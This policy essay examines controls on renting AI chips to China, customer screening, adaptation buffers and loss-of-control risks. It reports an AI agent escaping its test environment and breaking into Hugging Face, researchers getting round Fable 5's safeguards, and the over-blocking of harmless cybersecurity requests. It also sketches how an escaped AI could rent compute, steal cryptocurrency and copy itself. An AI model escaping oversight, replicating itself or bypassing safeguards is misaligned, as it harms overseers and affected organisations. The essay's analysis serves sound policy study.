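Nvidia says that refusing customers gives markets to foreign competitors. In a statement to Wccftech for *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, it said that export controls had handed them the world's second-largest commercial market, and that America "cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". That market is China, where Rhodium Group expects capital spending on AI to reach $139 billion in 2026.

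Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, and its short-term losses from the rule look small because it can sell the chips to other customers. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected results to stay strong after the rule because demand far exceeded supply.

The long-term loss depends on how quickly China can make its own chips. If Chinese factories remain far behind, foreign competitors can't take much of Nvidia's business, and refusing to rent does delay China. If they catch up, the United States loses the market and the delay ends. Refusing to rent may itself help them catch up, because it guarantees buyers for Huawei and Cambricon. Hugging Face observes that China's rollout of its own chips seemed to speed up as US controls tightened, although Beijing had its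 own reasons to support the industry.

Southeast Asia bears part of the cost of refusing to rent. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has Chinese owners or tenants. The share could reach 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and local banks are the largest known lenders. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it also wants the world to adopt American technology, but governments whose banks lose money on American chips may consider alternatives more seriously.

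The technology industry has used a similar argument against other controls. Roll Call reports that an industry group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI lobbied in September against a bill requiring location tracking on advanced chips, arguing that it would reinforce the idea that US products can't be trusted. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's campaign against such bills. The bills didn't concern renting, so companies' positions on them are only a rough guide to where they would stand on renting.

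The value of a few months' lead is even harder to estimate than the cost. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, at the centre of the debate over US technology controls. If AI is about to take over most AI research, a developer that reaches that point three months early might use the time to pull much further ahead. If progress continues at its current rate, a three-month lead mainly gives defenders a little more time to prepare. The case for refusing to rent is therefore stronger for those who expect AI to speed up its own development soon.

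Rhodium Group contrasts two policies: bargaining with China over technology, and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing. It expects something in between.

### Would supervised renting work better?

Egan and Heim would rather use the provider's power to measure, cap and cut off a customer's computing than impose a ban. They warn that a ban would push customers towards other suppliers, where American officials would see nothing.

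A cap could follow the frontier more closely than the November rule does. The latest estimates imply that a cap of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.4 million H100-hours, would keep a rival one year behind a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A customer could use that up in 12 days on 5,000 chips or in a year on 160. The government would raise the cap as frontier runs grew, and providers would have to pool their usage figures so that a customer couldn't use the full amount at each of them. The cap would also have to account for the chips the customer already owns.

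The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May 2026 that Washington may have left renting open on purpose. Open access can let the government see what Chinese technology companies are doing, preserves American market share and allows Washington to threaten a cutoff later. But in practice the government has not seen much, because providers had no duty to report what they saw. The newsletter column *Weekly* argues that providers should have to verify their customers and report them to federal authorities. It notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such customer checks.

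Cutting off a customer works only if it happens in time. Tencent's cluster in Japan could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. The US investigated Megaspeed for about two years before blacklisting it, long enough for eight such runs. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so a customer that loses access after 80 per cent of a run can keep the latest copy and finish elsewhere with the remaining fifth of the computing.

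Once a customer has trained a model on rented chips, it can copy the parameters out of the data centre. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on leased chips abroad and can then run those models elsewhere. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours. If the provider closes the account after that, it may prevent the customer from training another model, but it can't recover the one already copied.

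A provider could make it harder for a customer to copy a model off the cluster by limiting how much data leaves it. A limit well below the size of the model would still let the customer run a busy chatbot, because text takes up very little space. Roughly 350 billion tokens of answers would fit in 1,400 gigabytes. But the provider would also have to block every other way of removing the model, including engineers carrying it out on hard drives, and few companies would spend $100 million training a model that they couldn't remove.

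Supervision suits inference much better than training. A company that serves its users from rented chips depends on the provider every day, so a cut-off takes effect at once, but a customer that has already trained a model keeps it after losing access. A government could therefore block rentals of large training clusters and allow supervised inference, if providers could reliably tell the two apart.

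The November rule would allow such a policy, because BIS reviews applications case by case and could license a rental on condition that the provider reports usage and limits the size of training runs. BIS hasn't had time to show whether it will do this. Meanwhile, chip sellers have begun to refuse such business themselves.

### What happened in the first weeks?

Nvidia reportedly tightened its own terms before the government acted. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Financial Times report of 3 November that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Five people familiar with the matter said the condition applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia reportedly told companies about it orally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

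This would have ruled out a cluster built entirely for ByteDance. But a limit on the Chinese share of a provider's business lets Chinese customers rent more chips as the provider grows. If Nvidia measured services by the number of chips, a company with 100,000 B200s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, about 146 times the limit BIS set two weeks later.

Chinese companies had heard that new restrictions might be coming. On 12 November, Reuters reported that some had contacted data centres abroad about reserving capacity, and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). The report relied on three unnamed people.

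*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report based on two anonymous sources. After the rule took effect on 19 November, sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly told cloud companies that they wouldn't supply any chips if the buyer planned to rent even part of the capacity to Chinese firms. This is stricter than the rule, which permits rentals below its threshold and licensed rentals above it. A seller that refuses all such business doesn't have to work out what its customer's customers are doing.

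Nvidia also told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Meanwhile, sellers offered thousands of B300s for resale. People familiar with the sales told CNBC that many of the chips had been on their way to data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

| Price | Before the rule | After the rule |
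|---|---|---|
| Renting a B300 for an hour | $7.72 (end of October) | $7.19 (24 November) |
| B300 system on the black market | $2.8 million (9 November) | Up to $3.4 million (26 November) |

*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports the rental prices, which come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives the earlier black-market price, and Ferreira gives the later one.

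If the rule were working, prices would move in these directions, with chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent becoming cheaper for everyone else and chips inside China becoming more expensive. But rental prices had started falling in October, before the rule, and at $7.19 they were still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier. The black-market figures may describe different equipment, since Downing's headline gives the price of a "rack" and Ferreira's gives the price of a server. The later figure is also the top of a range. Two weeks of prices are too few to separate the rule's effect from the effects of Nvidia's own restrictions and the rush to reserve capacity.

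China objected at once. On 17 November, its Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Garcia Herrero thinks China's strongest leverage is its dominance in critical minerals, especially rare earths. The US-China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, nine days before comments on the rule close and more than a month before existing data centres need their licences.

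## What can cloud rules still do about misuse and loss of control?

A government can use cloud rules to learn that a dangerous ability is coming and to gain some time to prepare, but the rules can't permanently keep people from getting it. They are better suited to overseeing the few developers that train the most capable systems, which might be the first to escape human control.

### What is an adaptation buffer?

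Toner's alternative to nonproliferation starts from the gap between the best closed models and the models anyone can get. During that gap, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers can't do it yet. She calls this period the adaptation buffer. It opens when somebody can clearly forecast a dangerous ability, and closes when the ability is widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

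When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had written in its safety report on Deep Research that its models were on the verge of meaningfully helping novices do this.

Better forecasts lengthen the buffer by starting it sooner. Toner gives the example of uplift trials, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. Developers can also delay the buffer's end by keeping their newest models private, so that open equivalents appear only after months or years.

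The tests on Zero Energy, the hardened company network, show how a buffer might work for hacking. The table assumes that open-weight models stay 6 to 7 months behind and home machines nearly two years behind. Both estimates are based on very few models, and the longer one also depends on one engineer's forecast.

| When | Who can use the ability | Who could identify or refuse a user |
|---|---|---|
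| November 2026 | People with access to the closed model | The developer |
| Mid-2027 | Anyone who can rent or buy a few servers | The cloud provider, if the user rents |
| Second half of 2028 | Anyone with one gaming chip | Nobody |

Cloud providers matter most in the middle period, when the model is public but few people can run it at home. That period lasts a little over a year.

Toner wants governments and companies to use the buffer for large defensive projects, many of which don't involve AI. Against hacking, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, adding frontier models' capabilities to widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, her list includes vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better detection of outbreaks. She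 stresses that she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

She also admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and defenders would get no warning.

### What would cloud rules add?

Screening large customers could let officials start preparing for a new model sooner. Egan and Heim wanted officials to use their know-your-customer scheme to learn of sudden advances and identify the developers at the cutting edge. A provider learns of a frontier training run when it negotiates the contract, several months before anyone can use the model. But the provider can't tell from the contract what the model will be able to do, so officials would still have to test it.

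For misuse, officials would also want to know about developers who are catching up, especially those who publish their models' parameters. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the computing needed to match it falls tenfold a year. After one year, a follower would need about 3,200 H100s for three months, at a cost of $14 million. After two years, it would need 320 chips and $1.4 million. A provider could reasonably question every customer who places the larger order, but the smaller order looks like ordinary business. Screening therefore gives useful warning for a year or two after the ability appears, and for less time if the follower starts from a published model.

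Some developers already tell the government what they are building. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. Customer screening adds the most when a developer hasn't made such a promise or is unknown to officials.

Restrictions on renting could also extend the buffer before open-weight models catch up. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so the November 2026 rule might delay dangerous open-weight models even though its main target is a rival country. A delay of one to five months, depending on how much computing power Chinese developers lose, would put open-weight models seven months to a year behind in hacking ability. The gain would disappear if a developer outside China published an equally capable model first.

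Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss specialised models that need little computing power, some of which already raise concerns about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons. They would leave these models to other safeguards.

### How far can denial go?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for denying dangerous AI to terrorists and small hostile states. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far more harm with step-by-step help from an AI model.

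Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. Chips could report their location and shut down if moved across a border without permission. Developers would guard their models' parameters against terrorists and disloyal employees, though Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping out the most capable states is unrealistic. Finally, developers would train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and verify customers who want sensitive help, with each layer catching some of what the others missed.

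Tracking chips is the weakest layer against a small group that rents chips, because a chip in Virginia would correctly report its location whoever was using it. Hendrycks and colleagues support their focus on chips with a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing used to train models and the models' test performance. That is good evidence that more computing makes a better model, but the amount needed for any particular ability still falls each year.

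The two sides partly agree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" but say it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, and Toner supports short delays for the same reason. They differ over what to do when the delay runs out. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on publishing the parameters of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Toner expects controls on any fixed level of capability to eventually stop working.

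Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that defenders can catch up. A cure usually takes longer to develop than a pathogen, and a power company may run outdated software for years because it can't switch off its machines or because the software's maker has gone out of business. If defence is this slow, a buffer of seven months is much too short. This is the best argument for a longer delay, but it doesn't show how to get one. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They warn that a country that relies on denial will be very vulnerable if a breakthrough makes training cheaper. The fall in training costs supports their view, and Toner's, that denial works only for a limited time, even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how long defence takes.

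### Where else can someone stop misuse?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps between building a model and the damage someone does with it. Governments and companies can restrict which models exist and who gets them. They can also make attacks harder to attempt, stop attacks from succeeding or limit the harm afterwards, even when the attacker already has the model.

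The company that runs a closed model can recognise misuse more easily than a cloud provider can, because it can see what users ask. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues propose adding identity checks. A verified virologist could then get answers that an anonymous account couldn't, and a user who tried to trick the model would struggle to return under another name.

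This brings back the problem of false alarms. Anthropic blocks many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, to be more confident of stopping the harmful ones. It also keeps data from customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

These restrictions can also hamper defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyse the attack, because both companies limit what their models will do in cybersecurity, so it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, so in this case the American restrictions hindered a defender without preventing attackers from using the same substitute.

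After a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can check the identity of everyone who runs it. Withholding the parameters therefore protects against small misusers in a way that cloud screening can't. But a ban on publishing in one country doesn't bind developers in another. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might join an agreement because it also has reason to fear terrorists, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on dangerous weapons while they were enemies.

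Kapoor and Narayanan reply that enforcing such a ban would require governments to license the release of models and might lead to control over published research. They ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. The United States once put export controls on encryption software, then rolled them back after court rulings and executive branch decisions. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

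Almost everybody in this debate supports screening DNA orders. A company that makes DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer, and the check works equally well whether the buyer used a rented server, a home computer or a textbook. An attacker might still find a supplier that doesn't screen, and screening does nothing about hacking.

The closest equivalent for hacking is to fix software flaws and get the fixes installed quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals and power grids, and to pay outside experts who find flaws in their systems. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest spare capacity and plans for rapid repair, which limit the damage when an attack succeeds. All this requires money and cooperation from thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record at this kind of work, and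 think this is partly why restricting a few AI companies looks so attractive.

### What happened when the government controlled the model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted an AI model directly, rather than through chips or cloud providers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

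On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to withdraw them from all users in all regions.

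The Commerce Department often uses private letters to require licences for particular exports, such as chipmaking equipment for a named Chinese company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive, one such letter, unprecedented.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the order blocked access to an ability that foreigners could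 get elsewhere, so the buffer for that ability was already gone.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company also promised to share information about serious misuse and to give government testers more help.

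The order took effect within hours and reached users who needed only a few minutes of computing, which no rule based on the number of chips could do. Controlling the model worked in this case because Anthropic still held the parameters. If the publisher of an open-weight model received a similar letter, it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Congress could give this kind of control a stronger legal basis. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act appears to cover finished products such as chatbots, and IAPS thinks this would give BIS clear authority over access to American models. IAPS advises Congress to define the limits of that authority carefully. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

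### Does loss of control call for the same rules?

In a loss of control, AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people can't stop them. Toner says her argument for adaptation doesn't cover this danger. Societies have often adapted to technologies that gave criminals better tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways people could lose control of AI. In one, companies and armies could come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off is no longer practical. Cloud screening can't prevent this, because the customers are legitimate and want the systems they are running.

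A developer might also hand AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a model, each doing research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year, and people might not be able to check each new system before it built the next.

Preventing loss of control is a frontier-relative goal. Loss of control would probably happen first at a developer with one of the best models and a great many chips, so a threshold for oversight can rise as the frontier advances and still cover the right companies. Screening can help because there are so few of these companies. It also has to cover American companies, since a system that escapes control in the United States is no less dangerous than one that escapes in China. The November 2026 rule covers only customers from embargoed countries, so it doesn't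 meet this need.

Egan and Heim's scheme would include American developers. They suggest that if Congress or the government made today's voluntary safety commitments mandatory, a provider could ask for confirmation that a developer was complying before supplying it with computing above the threshold. Because their measure counts all the computing a customer rents, it would include the computing used to run 10,000 artificial researchers, which a limit on single training runs could miss.

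A cloud provider can tell officials who is using an enormous amount of computing, and can stop supplying it, but it can't tell them whether the developer has its AI systems under control. To find that out, officials would have to test the models and inspect the developer's precautions. Hendrycks and colleagues list precautions a developer could take, including cutting the AI off from outside networks, monitoring it for deception and having people review its work, but warn that current methods are only moderately reliable. Developers who own their data centres would need separate rules.

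Loss of control becomes a fixed-capability problem if someone deliberately releases a dangerous system. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but a much more capable agent told to survive and spread might succeed. If a certain level of capability is enough for that, the cost of reaching that level will fall each year, as it does for hacking. Oversight of the largest developers can influence how the first such system is built and guarded, but it can't stop a small group from building or downloading an equivalent some years later.

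### Could a runaway system rent its own machines?

An AI system that had escaped its developer would need computers to run on. In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more computing power, for example to copy itself. They propose checking that everyone who gets access to computing power is a legitimate legal entity.

Such a system could be a small customer. One copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 needs three servers with eight H100s each, which rent for about $35,000 a month at $2 per chip-hour. A model with 33 billion parameters fits on one chip, which rents for about $1,400 a month. Neither order would stand out. A hundred copies of the larger model would need 2,400 chips and cost $3.5 million a month. A provider would normally want to negotiate a contract with a person for an order that size.

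The check would have to cover every customer, including small ones. Egan and Heim suggest two tiers, with simple identity checks for everyone who rents infrastructure and a full investigation only above the frontier threshold. The identity checks could build on President Trump's 2021 order that cloud companies verify their customers to combat hacking.

The check avoids much of the false-alarm problem because the provider only has to confirm that the customer exists and doesn't have to guess the purpose of a job. If a company lets its own AI agent order servers, the provider can accept the order as long as it can trace the account to the company.

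Identity checks would stop an escaped AI system that had only a made-up name and a stolen card number, if the provider compared the details with official registers. They wouldn't stop one that took over a real customer's account, paid a person to open one or found a provider that didn't check. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an escaped system could also steal cryptocurrency to raise money, as North Korea does, and spread copies of itself across many data centres.

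An AI system that escapes human control might not rent any chips. The system that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own models, which the company was testing for hacking ability. The agent escaped its test environment in pursuit of its goal (Scientific American, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien (2026), in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. Identity checks on new cloud customers would not have stopped a break-in of that kind.

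A runaway AI system may also start out on machines that its developer rents legitimately. The provider has already verified that customer, so it is more useful to watch for an account suddenly using far more computing than usual, ask the developer whether the increase was intentional, and be ready to switch the machines off.
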